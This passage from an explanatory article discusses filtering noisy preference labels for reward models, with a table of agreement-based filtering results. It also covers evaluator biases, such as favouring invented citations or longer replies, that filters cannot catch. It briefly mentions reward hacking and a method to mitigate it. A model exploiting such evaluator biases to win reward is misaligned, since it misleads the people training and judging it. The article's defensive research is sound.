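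Filtering by confidence worked better, but only for some errors. The researchers kept a pair only if the reference reward implied at least a given probability that an evaluator would choose the better reply. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the pairs and still consistently improved the trained model when the errors came from hesitation or inaccurate scores. It didn't help when labels were reversed at random, because the filter removed close pairs, and random reversals are just as common among clear ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data. The filter also used the same reference reward that defined which labels were wrong, and developers don't have such a reward.

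Metcalf and colleagues filtered pairs by agreement among people, which a developer can measure. From the 200 pairs in the first round, they trained on the 100 with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random. The figures are the normalised returns of the resulting policies.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
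| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the most agreement were better than those with the least, but randomly selected pairs were better still for standing and much better for walking. For running, random and high-agreement pairs differed by no more than the usual variation.

Filtering could help more in the language experiments, where close pairs contained most of the errors and there were enough labels that losing half did little harm. Each of the crowd's labels already combined fifty votes, so few random errors remained. Selecting for agreement mainly changed which behaviours the reward model saw, and probably left it with too many obvious pairs and too few that showed where two behaviours are about equally good. The test covers only one round of labels, from before the figure had learned anything, so agreement might be a better guide later in training.

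### Biases that survive all of this

None of the methods for fitting or filtering labels can detect a bias that nearly all the labels share. If most evaluators favour answers with invented citations, a filter will accept their labels as consistent and flag those from the rare evaluator who looked the source up. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

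A small checked set can reveal such a bias, provided the checkers don't share it. Correcting for it is harder. If evaluators approve 98% of the wrong answers that cite invented sources, and never reject a correct one, CleanRM's formula divides by 0.02, which multiplies every remaining error by 50. Relabeling those answers is then cheaper than extracting information from the old labels.

Developers can also build the reward model so that it depends less on superficial features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write a reply's reward as a sum of non-negative factors and use a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. They intend this to suppress accidental associations, such as one between reward and length. This could work if length merely happens to accompany good replies in the data, but if evaluators choose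 replies because they are longer, a length factor helps to explain their labels and training may keep it.

Evaluators with a bias of that kind need different information or a different task. NVIDIA let its evaluators search the internet, so they could discover that a source didn't exist. A developer who suspects a preference for length can have someone write pairs of replies with the same content, one padded and one concise, and see which evaluators choose. With a few hundred such pairs, the developer could directly measure the bonus for padding and subtract it from the learned reward.
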